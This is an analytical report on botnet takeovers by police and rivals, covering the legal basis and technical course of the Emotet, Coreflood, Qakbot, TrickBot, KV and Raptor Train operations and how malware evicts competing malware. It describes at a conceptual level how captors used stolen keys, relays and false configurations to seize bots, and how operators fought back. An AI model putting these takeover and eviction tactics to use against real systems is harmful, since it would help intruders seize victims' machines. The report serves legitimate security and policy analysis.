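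A search warrant is a slightly odd way to authorize changing someone's software. The application dealt with this by treating the operators' encryption keys and server lists as evidence and tools of a crime, which the police would "seize or copy" from the infected computers. In practice, the police seized them by overwriting them. The warrant also covered the addresses and routing information that the police needed to check whether the operators still controlled a bot. It did not let the police collect other content or otherwise change how the computers worked.

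In the application, the agent described the file only as a way to separate the computers from the botnet, and did not mention that it would remove Emotet on 25 April. The removal would stop the program from starting, which is a bigger change than replacing its address list, even if few victims would object.

Each warrant ran for at most fourteen days. The FBI's third warrant expired on 19 February, and it applied for a fourth on 22 February. It had to keep returning to court because police could not choose when a bot would fetch the file. The fourth warrant would have run out in early March, about seven weeks before the removal. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) noted some uncertainty about whether the April removal included American computers, which this gap may help to explain. Hasherezade and Segura described a date check but no location check, so American machines that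 already had the file presumably removed Emotet with the rest, unless police had served them a different version.

It was also unclear whether the FBI needed a warrant. Foreign officers had replaced the file on servers abroad, and US constitutional limits on searches generally don't bind foreign police who act on their own. But a court may apply those limits when American agents take a large enough part. The FBI had worked closely with its partners, so the agent asked for the warrant "out of an abundance of caution" in case a court considered the operation a joint venture.

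The European police also had legal problems. Emotet used IP addresses instead of domain names, and its servers changed constantly, so a court order listing specific machines would soon have been out of date. Bertram described a "hybrid" German court order that combined seizure with technical measures and covered servers that investigators found later. German prosecutors also had to ask other countries to carry out measures that local law might not allow. The Netherlands could help because a new law allowed its police to hack.

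All these orders had to accommodate an operation that crossed national borders. The police sent their file to any bot that requested an update, whatever country it was in. This avoided the delays and gaps of the later country-by-country removal of PlugX, but it also meant running police code on computers in countries that had not taken part in the decision.

### Coreflood, ten years earlier

The FBI had already commanded a botnet, Coreflood, in 2011, before the exception in Rule 41 existed. Coreflood recorded keystrokes to steal financial information and had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. On 12 April that year, the US government seized five command servers and the domain names the bots used to find them. The FBI replaced the servers with two substitutes, which ordered Coreflood to stop running whenever an American bot checked in.

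The legal basis was a civil lawsuit against thirteen unnamed defendants. The *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) from the US District Court for the District of Connecticut relied on laws that let the government ask a court to stop fraud and illegal interception. It prohibited the defendants from running Coreflood on other people's computers, and the stop command enforced the prohibition. The judge also considered the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. She found that the need to protect the public went beyond ordinary law enforcement and made individual warrants impracticable, and that the measure was "minimally intrusive".

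Her order permitted less than the police later did with Emotet. The substitute server could send the stop command only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. It could keep only a bot's address, the network port and the time of contact. The stop command's effect was temporary, because Coreflood tried to start again every time the computer restarted. The FBI had to keep answering the bots for the effect to last, whereas the police had to do nothing more once a computer had installed the Emotet file.

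Check-ins from American computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, as eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* (2011) reported from court papers. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) presented this as a nearly 90 percent reduction in the size of the American part of the botnet. The government's lawyers acknowledged in a footnote that the number of check-ins could differ from the number of computers, since a computer could check in several times a day if its owner restarted it and would not check in at all if it stayed off. The court's privacy limits kept the FBI from reading the data that would have identified each bot, so it controlled the botnet without knowing how many computers were in it.

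Check-ins from abroad also fell by more than 75 percent, although the FBI sent no stop commands there. The foreign figures are a rough comparison group. If they show what would have happened in the United States without the command, then most of the fall had another cause. The FBI agent Briana Neumiller gave two possible reasons why the botnet was shrinking in her sworn statement, *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011). Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could finally release signatures that recognised its latest version, and people who learned of the infection may have disconnected or cleaned their computers. The first reason is more likely to explain the fall abroad, because the FBI's warnings had probably reached few foreign victims by then.

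The stop command may still have been useful despite this comparison. The counts begin on 13 April, a day after the FBI started sending it, so they leave out any immediate effect. The number of check-ins was also a poor measure of whether the command achieved its purpose, which was to prevent theft while the owners cleaned up. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate calmly because the malware was no longer running. The last day counted, 22 April, was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off, so the holiday may explain part of the final drop.

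The FBI wanted written consent from each owner before removing Coreflood. Neumiller stated that the FBI had successfully tested the malware's own uninstall command, which could also reverse some of its changes to Windows, and that the process did not affect users' files. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that an FBI agent later testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent and that the substitute server had uninstalled Coreflood from 19,000 computers. That is a small share of hundreds of thousands of infections. Asking for consent protected the owners' rights, but it meant that most of the decline had to come from antivirus software and the owners themselves.

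When the US Department of Justice later asked a court for a substitute server against Bugat, a botnet also known as Dridex, it cited Coreflood and Gameover Zeus as cases in which courts had authorised one.

### Emotet's return

Emotet came back in mid-November 2021, almost ten months after the takeover and less than seven months after the removal. Its operators had help from TrickBot, a botnet that had survived separate actions by Microsoft and US Cyber Command in 2020. Emotet had once installed TrickBot for paying customers, but The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that computers already infected with TrickBot were now downloading Emotet. Cryptolaemus, a research group that had tracked Emotet for years, said the two gangs had done this before. The group thought the new botnet was fairly small and had not yet seen it send spam.

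The spam started almost at once. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, found emails from 15 November that carried infected Word and Excel files, and a computer he infected in his laboratory began sending more. The emails posed as replies in real conversations, which the operators had presumably stolen from earlier victims. If so, they had kept that data even though the takeover had cut off their access to the infected machines.

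Duncan also noticed that the new bots encrypted their traffic with HTTPS, the protocol that secure websites use, while the old ones had used unencrypted web connections. This made the traffic harder to pick out and inspect on a network. Encryption would not have stopped the method that police used in January, because police who control the server can still answer the bots. To prevent a repeat, the operators would have needed to protect their central servers or keep the power to approve updates off those servers.

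Emotet's operators built a new botnet using TrickBot, a second piece of malware that the police had left in place. The police had already given up control of the old bots by then. Torpig's operators had also relied on malware that their opponents had left in place, Mebroot, although TrickBot belonged to another gang and Mebroot was used to recover an existing botnet. Emotet's new botnet sent spam in bursts, with breaks of several months, until at least the spring of 2023.

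## The Qakbot takeover of 2023

When police took over Emotet, Qakbot's operators had central servers in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia, but within 24 hours they moved them all to Russia, according to an analysis quoted in The CyberWire's *Operation Duck Hunt bags Qakbot*. That made it harder for police in a cooperating country to enter the servers and swap a file, as they had with Emotet. The FBI still took over the botnet in August 2023. It got in through Qakbot's relays, which were themselves infected computers, and used them to send the other bots an uninstaller. Three and a half months later someone was distributing a new version of Qakbot on a small scale.

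### Relays on victims' computers

Qakbot appeared in about 2008 as a program for stealing bank passwords. By 2023 its operators were selling access to infected computers to ransomware gangs and taking a share of the ransoms. In the US Department of Justice warrant application of 21 August 2023, an FBI agent described a company that paid the Conti gang a ransom of about $100,000, of which about $48,000 apparently went to Qakbot's administrators.

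Qakbot's operators turned some of their bots into relays by sending them an extra module, called a "supernode", that made them forward traffic between the other bots and the Tier 2 servers. CISA's *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, counted 853 relays in 63 countries in June 2023. The FBI put the number of relays on each bot's list at 10 to 20, while Team Cymru's *Visualizing QakBot Infrastructure* gives 100 to 150 addresses per list and adds that bots used only a fraction of them. The FBI's figure may therefore cover only the relays in use.

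According to the network company Lumen, this design helped the operators because defenders block relays by address, and a botnet that keeps promoting new bots to relays keeps changing the addresses. But home connections can be slow, and a system update or a careful owner can wipe a relay at any time, so the operators needed a steady supply of replacements.

Qakbot's operators also had to be able to install modules on bots remotely, because that was how they turned a bot into a relay. Anyone else with the right keys could install modules the same way.

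### Inside the administrators' computers

The FBI got the keys by accessing computers that Qakbot's administrators used. The warrant application doesn't explain how the FBI gained access. Donald Alway, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, said investigators had reached the online panel that criminals used to monitor and control the botnet (Krebs on Security, 2023).

A second application, the US Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), describes how the administrators' computers led the FBI to Qakbot servers around the world, including eight in the United States. One of the eight ran twelve virtual machines, each with a different antivirus program, apparently so that the operators could check whether new versions of their malware would be detected. Two others seemed to hold email stolen from companies, 333 GB from one and 55 GB from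 another. FBI staff were testing some of these servers in June 2023, so the FBI must have had access to the administrators' computers for about two months before it acted.

That access also let the FBI bypass a defence that had stopped other captors. Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* reports that the servers used to replace the operators' servers could interact with infected machines only if they had a certificate for signing messages. Qakbot therefore seems to have authenticated commands, but the FBI apparently held the signing key. Signed updates would probably not have protected Emotet either, if the police could also have obtained the key.

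### Turning the relays first

The warrant application sets out the plan in four steps:

1. The FBI identifies the relays that are in use at the time.
2. An FBI computer contacts each relay, using Qakbot's own commands and keys, and tells it to replace its supernode module with one written by the FBI. The new module contains a new encryption key.
3. The FBI tells the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' Tier 2 servers.
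4. Bots contact the relays as usual and reach the FBI server, which tells them to download an uninstaller.

The FBI had to replace the key before redirecting the relays. Otherwise both sides would have held the key, and the operators could have used the same built-in commands to direct the relays back. Once the FBI module was installed on a relay, the operators could no longer communicate with it. This also cut them off from the ordinary bots, which received their orders through the relays.

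The ordinary bots kept the same software, keys and list of addresses, but their traffic now went to an FBI server. The FBI did not have to find or alter any of these bots beforehand. Somewhat fewer than a thousand relays gave the FBI access to a botnet that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

Taking the relays first cut the operators off from their bots before the uninstaller went out. Sending it from the operators' own control panel, which the FBI could already reach, might seem simpler, but it would have left the operators connected. They could have noticed their bots disappearing and sent the rest an update with new keys, much as Torpig's operators did through Mebroot.

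The plan's weak point was any relay the FBI missed. Relays changed often, so a list could go out of date quickly, and a bot that tried every address in turn might still find a relay connected to the operators. Other police forces reduced this risk by acting against the operators' servers at the same time. ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won’t be forever* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency temporarily shut down Qakbot servers, and that agencies elsewhere kept the operators from logging in while the FBI took control. A missed relay would then have had no working server to forward traffic to. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because they were used together.

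The warrant relied on the same exception to Rule 41 as the Emotet warrants and covered only computers in the United States. But only some of the relays were in the country, and the FBI agent wrote that computers "throughout the world" would download the file. As with Emotet, the operation reached computers in many countries whose courts had not considered it.

### What outsiders saw on 25 August

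Secureworks, a security company that had been tracking Qakbot, saw the botnet begin distributing a new file at 23:27 UTC on Friday 25 August. At about the same time, the operators' central servers stopped responding and other servers replaced some of them. The German company G DATA Advanced Analytics, which was also monitoring the botnet, received the file that night. *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) dated the file to 16 August, five days before the FBI applied for its warrant. The file's digital fingerprint matches the one CISA later published for the FBI's uninstaller.

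There is therefore good independent evidence that the bots accepted the FBI's file through Qakbot's own network. The evidence about the relays is weaker, because neither company described the FBI module and the main public account of it is an affidavit written before the operation. But the Justice Department confirmed afterwards that the FBI had redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers.

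The uninstaller was tiny and did little more than send Qakbot a command to quit. To avoid detection, Qakbot deleted its own file from the disk while it was running, along with the entry that made Windows start it, and restored both when the computer shut down. The quit command skipped the restoration, so Qakbot was gone once it stopped. Eckardt thought that Qakbot's developers had probably meant the command for updates, when a new copy of the program stops the old one and takes its place.

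Eckardt found two cases in which this would fail. The uninstaller depended on a Microsoft software component that some older Windows computers lacked, and it would crash on those. The server also sent it as a type of command that Qakbot had supported only since November 2022. Older versions replied with an error, and in G DATA's tests the server kept sending the same command anyway. Eckardt expected few such cases and considered the remaining bots fairly harmless, since they would find either no working server or one that police controlled. That is probably right, but it assumes that nobody with the old keys, which the operators presumably still had, would later get control of an address on a bot's list.

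Switched-off computers were probably a bigger gap. A running bot called its relay every one to four minutes, so it would have received the uninstaller soon after the FBI took control of that relay. Many office computers in Europe would have been off by late Friday evening and would not have contacted a relay until Monday. When the Justice Department announced the operation on Tuesday 29 August, it described the removal as still under way, saying that Qakbot "is being deleted". The FBI had asked for fourteen days to distribute its files. Unlike Emotet's bots, Qakbot's had no stored removal date, so each one had to reach the FBI's server while the server was still responding.

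### How many computers

The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* said that the FBI had identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to have been infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. According to the warrant application, these figures came from internet addresses the FBI had collected for about 700,000 computers that had an active infection at some time between September 2022 and 15 June 2023. About 200,000 of those computers seemed to be in the United States and still infected.

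The worldwide figure is therefore a footprint over nine and a half months, although the agent also described it as the number of victims "as of June 2023". Counts of addresses over months are a poor guide to the number of machines, and the live population must have been much smaller. CISA said only that it was "thousands" of computers at any given time, which is too vague to correct the worldwide figure.

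A second figure of 700,000 makes the first more doubtful. The FBI copied the operators' database of infections and gave parts of it to Shadowserver, an organisation that sends network owners free reports about infected machines. According to Shadowserver (2023), the database recorded over 700,000 separate infections in 230 countries and territories, but over the four years from July 2019 to August 2023. Each record contained the computer's name, the first and last times the bot made contact, and the last address it used, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). A bot that changed its address would apparently have kept the same record.

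If the database was complete, 700,000 infections over four years would mean considerably fewer in the last nine and a half months. The FBI's count of addresses may have been inflated, as Torpig's was, or officials may have attached different periods to the same number. The database is also flawed, because it includes some security researchers' test machines. FBI officials also gave a much higher estimate, in the millions, for the botnet's whole lifetime, according to The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams*.

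None of these figures is the number of computers on which the uninstaller ran, and the Justice Department does not appear to have published that number. Krebs on Security wrote that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers, without saying where the figure came from. If that is right, the FBI reached somewhere between 3 and 13 percent of the 700,000 addresses it had listed but, as with Emotet, it probably reached a much larger share of the bots that were still active.

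The FBI should have a better figure, because it designed its server to record the address of every bot that made contact so that it could notify the owners. Outsiders could not produce one. Shadowserver normally counts infected machines when they contact a sinkhole, but it pointed out that this would not work once the FBI had deleted the malware. Police had held Emotet's bots for three months, but the FBI held most of Qakbot's only long enough to send them the uninstaller. The operation is good evidence that someone with the keys can steer and command a botnet, but it provides little evidence of how long the FBI could have kept control.

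### What the operation left in place

The uninstaller left any other malware on the computer, as the FBI agent had told the court. Shadowserver knew of computers that had been infected with Emotet before Qakbot, and of others where intruders had installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals use to move through a network. Shadowserver asked the owners to look for other infections.

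The operators also seem to have stayed free. US officials would not say whether they had arrested or questioned anyone, and the State Department offered a reward for information about the operators. Police seized $8.6 million of the operators' cryptocurrency and more than 50 servers. The FBI said seizing the servers would "permanently dismantle" the botnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That may be true of the network that existed in August 2023, but the operators still had their skills and presumably their source code.

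The group behind Qakbot may not have stopped working after the takeover. Security Affairs' *QakBot threat actors are still operational after the August takedown* reported that Cisco's security researchers had linked the group to an email campaign that started in early August, before the takeover, and was still running afterwards. The campaign distributed a ransomware program called Ransom Knight and Remcos, a program for controlling other people's computers. If Cisco was right, the group had lost its bots but could still send malicious email.

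### Qakbot's return and its alleged leader

Qakbot itself reappeared on 11 December 2023. Microsoft found a small campaign aimed at the hospitality industry. The sender posed as an employee of the US tax authority and emailed a PDF with a link to an installer, which started Qakbot. According to The Hacker News (2023), the program had a previously unseen version number, and the security company Zscaler noted that it encrypted its traffic with AES, a standard cipher. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* called this the first Qakbot campaign since the takeover.

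The operators were trying to infect new computers, and nothing suggests that they had recovered the old ones. The same had happened with Emotet, but Qakbot came back after three and a half months instead of almost ten. The new encryption, like Emotet's switch to HTTPS, would not have stopped someone who held the operators' keys.

In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, whom they accused of leading the group since 2008. In the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), prosecutors say the group replaced the botnet with another way into companies. The attackers signed some of a company's employees up for huge numbers of email subscriptions, which flooded their inboxes. Posing as technical staff who could fix the problem, they then persuaded the employees to run malicious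 code or give access to a computer. Ransomware gangs used this access to attack the company.

This must have taken more work for each victim than a botnet that infected computers automatically, but it could still pay well. The indictment lists eight payments to Gallyamov. The largest, 19.8 bitcoin, came on 17 January 2025, almost seventeen months after the takeover, and he allegedly received another 9.4 bitcoin a week later. If the allegations are true, the group lost its botnet but stayed in business. The list is a selection of payments, so we can't tell from it whether the group's total income fell.

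Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov. Most of the increase from $8.6 million came from the rising price of bitcoin. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the FBI seized over 170 bitcoin in 2023 and only about 30 more in April 2025, along with tokens tied to the dollar. The announcement did not report an arrest.

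Evidence of Qakbot activity since then is thin. CircleID's *QakBot Named a 2026 Top Malware Threat* found that 15 internet addresses had looked up 18 domain names from a published list of those connected with Qakbot between 23 December 2025 and 20 January 2026. Security researchers or automated scanners could have made these lookups. Even if they all came from infected computers, 15 addresses would be a tiny fraction of the botnet that the FBI took over.

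## Takeovers that the operators resisted

In three cases the operators noticed the takeover while it was under way and fought back. The criminals behind TrickBot had their servers working again within a day of an attack in September 2020, but they apparently never recovered the bots that had already accepted a false configuration. In December 2023 Chinese state hackers tried to reinfect thousands of routers in their KV botnet while the FBI was removing their malware, but they failed to revive the botnet's main part. Another Chinese group responded to a takeover in September 2024 by attacking the FBI's servers, then abandoned its network, Raptor Train. Qakbot's operators, by contrast, seem to have had no chance to fight for their bots, because the FBI cut them off before sending the uninstaller.

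### TrickBot and the false configuration

TrickBot stole bank passwords from Windows computers and later gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. Its bots got the addresses of their command servers from a configuration file that the operators updated periodically. On 22 September 2020, the bots began receiving a file that listed the infected computer's own address as the command server. A bot that accepted this file would try to connect to its own machine and receive no commands.

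The security company Intel 471 saw this through imitation bots it ran, which reported to TrickBot's servers. Intel 471's *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) says the servers stopped responding correctly soon after the false file went out. They came back the same day and at first still handed out the false file, but later they sent correct ones to any bots still in contact. On 1 October someone sent out a false file again, so the operators had probably not found or closed the intruder's way in.

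Intel 471 first guessed that a vigilante researcher was responsible. On 9 October the Washington Post, citing four unnamed officials, attributed the attack to US Cyber Command, a branch of the Defense Department. Krebs on Security (2022) later attributed it to the National Security Agency instead. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the same person heads both organisations. The US government had not officially commented when the press reported the attack.

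The best evidence of what the attack did to the bots comes from the operators. In 2022 someone leaked internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang that relied on TrickBot. A leader called Hof wrote that the intruder knew how the bots worked, had a private key and had uploaded the file to the administrators' panel. As with Qakbot, the key did not protect the bots from an outsider who had it.

If a TrickBot bot could reach none of its servers, it would look up a name on EmerDNS, a decentralised naming system in which no registrar can suspend a name. The operators could point that name to a new server, and Intel 471 expected them to recover bots this way. Hof had already explained to his colleagues on 23 September why this would fail, writing, "I don't know how to get them back." Bots accepted a new configuration only if its version number was higher than that of the old one, and the intruder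 had given the false file the highest possible number. The bots would therefore download a correct file through EmerDNS and then reject it.

Hof was writing only a day after the attack, and his colleagues may have found a solution later. But his leaked opinion is better evidence than an outsider's forecast, because he gave it privately and had strong reason to want the bots back.

### How many bots TrickBot lost

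Published estimates of the attack's effect seem to contradict one another. Intel 471 thought it very likely that the operators had lost "several thousands" of bots on 22 September. *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, a report by another security company, CrowdStrike, counted almost 10,000 separate downloads of the false file by mid-October. Alex Holden, founder of Hold Security, told the NZ Herald that the attack had temporarily broken communications with most of the bots, but SecurityWeek wrote that it had isolated only a relatively small percentage of them.

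These claims could all be true. While the servers were down, no bot could get useful orders, so the operators would briefly have lost contact with most of the botnet. Only the bots that downloaded the false file in those hours would have stayed out of contact. Ten thousand is about one percent of the million devices that, according to Microsoft, TrickBot had infected since 2016. That million covers four years of infections, so ten thousand was a larger share of the bots active at the time, but nobody seems to have published the number of active bots.

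Someone also reportedly added false records to TrickBot's database of infected computers. Holden told Krebs on Security (2020) that the database held data from 2.7 million computers at the end of September and more than seven million by 1 October. The new records included the names of banks and the Department of Defense, presumably to hide the real victims among fake ones. Intel 471 could not verify this, and pointed out that an intruder could have added the records directly or sent them from imitation bots. The second method would not have required access to the servers.

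TrickBot's operators made up their losses with new infections. From 14 October, CrowdStrike saw Emotet installing TrickBot on computers it controlled, which CrowdStrike considered very likely an attempt to replace lost bots. By then TrickBot's activity was back to its usual pace. According to Krebs on Security, the gang needed several weeks to rebuild its servers and infect tens of thousands of new computers. By late October its network reached into 428 American medical facilities, and one manager proposed attacking them all with ransomware in one week. At least a dozen healthcare organisations were hit that week, which was apparently not much worse than usual.

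The operators therefore lost some bots and several weeks' work, but they stayed in business. The attack may have been meant to do no more than that, since CyberScoop reported that Cyber Command wanted a temporary disruption and expected the operators to regroup. The intruder could send the bots a file of his choice, and he used it to make them unreachable by anyone, including himself. Intel 471 argued that a lasting effect would require an update that removed TrickBot from the machines, together with action against the servers and the operators. Police used such an update on Emotet three months later.

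### Microsoft's pursuit of the servers

On 12 October 2020 Microsoft announced a separate operation against TrickBot's servers. The company had obtained a court order, partly on the grounds that the operators were infringing its copyright, and asked hosting companies to disconnect the servers. This was a takedown rather than a capture, since Microsoft sent the bots nothing, but it is one of the few cases with figures for how quickly operators replaced the servers they lost.

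Intel 471 initially saw no significant effect from Microsoft's operation on TrickBot's ability to reach infected computers. It found 19 working TrickBot servers on the day of the announcement. Microsoft's list had 18 server addresses, but the operators were still giving only four of them to their bots.

Microsoft then returned to court repeatedly as new servers appeared. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives the position on 18 October:

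| Servers | Identified | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| In use when the operation began | 69 | 62 |
| Added by the operators afterwards | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 |

The seven servers still running from the first group were infected household and office devices. These were harder to disconnect, mostly because an internet provider had to clean them without cutting off the customer. Microsoft said it could find a new server, work out the legal procedure and disable the server in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of being told.

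These are Microsoft's figures for its own success, and they cover only the servers it had found. But Intel 471 provided some independent support. According to TechTarget, the company had been sceptical a week or so earlier but now found that the latest version of TrickBot could not connect to any of its intended servers.

Even so, the operators had channels that Microsoft could not close through a hosting company. TrickBot could communicate over Tor, a network that hides a server's location, and Intel 471 found on 12 October that the EmerDNS name still led to a known TrickBot server. Bots that had only lost their servers could still use the EmerDNS backup, but bots with the false file could not. TrickBot later helped Emotet return and survived into 2022.

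### Routers that forgot the FBI's fix

The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, sent its traffic through them so that its intrusions into American infrastructure would appear to come from ordinary American connections.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which a judge approved on 6 December 2023, describes how the FBI would use the botnet's own commands. One command requested each infected router's address and the addresses of the machines that sent it commands. A router without the malware would not reply, so the FBI could tell which devices to clean. A second command instructed the malware to delete itself. The published text redacts several technical details, so it is unclear whether the FBI needed a key.

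Deleting the malware would still have left the routers open to the same attack, and their manufacturers no longer issued security updates. The FBI therefore also planned temporary barriers. A US Department of Justice application in the same case describes commands that would block the malware's communications with the rest of the botnet and make any surviving copy communicate only with itself. Another command would shut down the encrypted tunnel that the hackers used to reach a router.

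Restarting the router erased both the malware, which existed only in working memory, and the FBI's changes. The FBI agent had ruled out installing software and wanted owners to be able to reverse the changes. But an owner who restarted the router, as people often do when a connection is slow, would get back a clean router with its old weakness and no protection. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned of this in January 2024 and urged owners to replace the devices.

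The removal date that police stored on Emotet's bots was more durable, but they interfered more with the victims' computers to put it there.

### The attempt to rebuild the KV botnet

The operators noticed that they were losing routers. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*, a report by the network company's research team, reconstructs their response from traffic that crossed Lumen's network:

| Date | Event |
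|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | A backup server contacts a bot for the first time; the operators attack about 171 NetGear firewalls |
| 6 December | A judge signs the first known FBI warrant |
| 8 December | The operators work for eight hours and target about 2,098 addresses |
| 9 December | They work for about ten hours and target about 3,246 addresses |
| 11 December | They work for one more hour and target about 270 addresses |
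| 12–13 December | Lumen blocks the botnet's known servers |
| 3 January 2024 | Last observed contact between a bot and the backup server |
| 8 January | Lumen blocks the backup server |

The operators were probably already expanding when they began using the backup server a day before the warrant, because they had also attacked hundreds of cameras in late November. The server's timing might suggest that they had advance warning, but the long sessions on 8 and 9 December are better evidence that they had noticed the FBI. Until then they had averaged just over 100 infected devices a month.

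Lumen counted 3,045 devices that the operators contacted during the surge. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all such firewalls connected to the internet. The total of 3,045 is hard to reconcile with the 3,246 addresses Lumen gives for 9 December alone, so both figures are best treated as roughly three thousand.

The number of devices the operators won back is less certain. Lumen found that 630 of the 3,045 devices had contacted the server that distributed the malware on more than one day in December, and described this as a reinfection rate of about 21 percent. But a second contact could mean that the first attempt to infect the device had failed. Some of the devices may never have been in the botnet before, and the FBI's warrant did not cover those outside the United States.

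The KV part of the botnet did not recover. Lumen had blocked all traffic on its network to the operators' servers, saw no new servers during January, and concluded that this part was no longer effectively active. Lawfare credited the combination of the FBI's commands and Lumen's blocks. That seems right, because the FBI could clean routers only in the United States, while Lumen could not clean routers but could cut off bots in other countries when their traffic crossed its network.

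The FBI seems to have left alone a second group of bots, which Lumen called JDY. The hackers used it to scan the internet for possible targets. It shrank from about 1,500 bots to about 650 by mid-January, and its relay server was inactive for 15 days, perhaps because the operators were busy trying to save the other group.

By 2026 JDY had grown back to about its size before December 2023. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs found more than 1,500 devices in it that year and wrote that it had more than doubled since the takedown, but that measures growth from its lowest point. More importantly, JDY had once consisted entirely of two models of Cisco router and now included devices from several other manufacturers, so a fix for one product would no longer reach most of it. The operators also managed it through Tor. Volt Typhoon had meanwhile gone back to old Cisco and NetGear routers, according to Computer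 Weekly's *China's Volt Typhoon rebuilds botnet in wake of takedown* (2024).

### Raptor Train and the attack on the FBI

Raptor Train was a far larger network. Integrity Technology Group, a listed company in Beijing, built it from routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. Customers could log in to an online application and choose commands for particular infected devices. The FBI believes the company was also responsible for the intrusions that security firms attribute to a group called Flax Typhoon.

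In September 2024 the FBI took control of the operators' servers under a court order and used them to send disabling commands to the malware. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* puts the network at more than 200,000 devices. Axios' *Chinese hacking "typhoons" threaten U.S. infrastructure* (2024) puts it at more than 260,000 as of June, about half of them in the United States. Devices may have dropped out over the summer, or the two figures may cover different periods. Neither figure counts the devices that received the commands. According to Axios, FBI director Christopher Wray said only that the FBI and its partners had hijacked "thousands" the week before.

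Wray described the struggle in a speech on 18 September. When the operators realised what was happening, they tried to move their bots to new servers and flooded the FBI's systems with traffic. Help Net Security's *FBI forced Flax Typhoon to abandon its botnet* (2024) quotes him as saying that the FBI and its partners dealt with the attack and found the new servers "in a matter of hours". As the FBI turned to those servers, the operators shut them down and abandoned the botnet.

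The flood was a sensible countermeasure because someone who captures a botnet through its servers has to keep those servers reachable until the bots have received their orders. An operator who knocks them offline gains time to redirect the bots. According to an official description quoted in the newsletter tuzarapost, the malware carried domain names that led to its command servers. If the operators still controlled some of those names, they could have pointed them at the new servers without reaching each device.

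Wray's account comes from the winning side, and he was guessing when he said the operators gave up because they had finally realised their opponent was the FBI. The Justice Department confirmed the flood of traffic and said that it failed, but did not explicitly say who was behind it. Lumen independently measured the KV botnet, but no independent measurement of this contest supports the claim that the operators withdrew within hours.

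### Why the contests ended differently

TrickBot's backup name and Torpig's Mebroot were both second channels, but only Mebroot is known to have returned bots to their operators. Mebroot could replace Torpig completely. TrickBot's backup could deliver only another configuration file, which had to pass the version check that the intruder had already used against the operators. A second channel is therefore much less useful if a captor can use the first to change what the bots will accept from the second.

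A captor doesn't need a long head start. TrickBot's operators knew within hours that something was wrong, but by then thousands of bots had apparently taken the false file. The FBI asked to act against the KV botnet at any time of day or night because it feared that the hackers would notice and respond. After the first hours, the captor must find the operators' new servers before many bots reach them. Microsoft and the FBI both claimed to have done this in hours. Lumen took over a month to block the KV botnet's backup server, but the operators still failed, probably because so few infected routers were left to use it.

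None of the captors cut off the operators' means of infecting machines. TrickBot's operators could send more spam or get bots through Emotet, and Volt Typhoon still had plenty of old routers to infect. Raptor Train's operators may well have been able to infect devices again, so their withdrawal was probably a choice. A ransomware gang can keep working after its servers become known, as long as victims pay. But a spying group uses a botnet to hide, and a network that the FBI is watching can expose whoever connects to it.

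The captors' task was also easier because they did not try to keep the bots. They disabled the malware, deleted it or cut it off from everyone, so they had to keep the operators out only until they had sent those commands. Anyone who wanted to continue using a captured botnet would have had to defend it against the same countermeasures for as long as they held it.

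## Malware that takes machines from other malware

Criminals often take infected machines from one another and, unlike the police, want to keep using them. Usually the newcomer's malware deletes the rival malware it finds and stays on the machine. Much more rarely, one group takes over another's bots with the original software still running, and the best-documented cases of this involve spies. Most of the record is therefore evidence of how poorly people secure routers and cameras, and only a few cases show an outsider turning a working agent to a new purpose.

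### How one program evicts another

In early 2004 the email worm NetSky removed two competing worms, Bagle and MyDoom, from the Windows computers it infected, and the worms' authors traded insults in their code. KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye vs. ZeuS Rivalry* called such taunts common and added that rival gangs often try to take infected machines from each other. In 2010 SpyEye, a kit for stealing bank passwords, included an option to remove Zeus, a better-known kit of the same kind. A buyer who used it no longer had to share the victim's passwords with whoever had installed Zeus.

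The method has changed little since then. The new malware breaks into a machine, often through the same weakness the existing malware used, such as a default password. It searches the running programs for names or behaviour typical of other malware, then stops and deletes any it finds. Some malware then blocks that way in so that other malware can't remove it in turn.

Malware can delete a rival bot without knowing how that bot receives commands, so a bot that verifies every command is as easy to delete as one that accepts commands from anyone.

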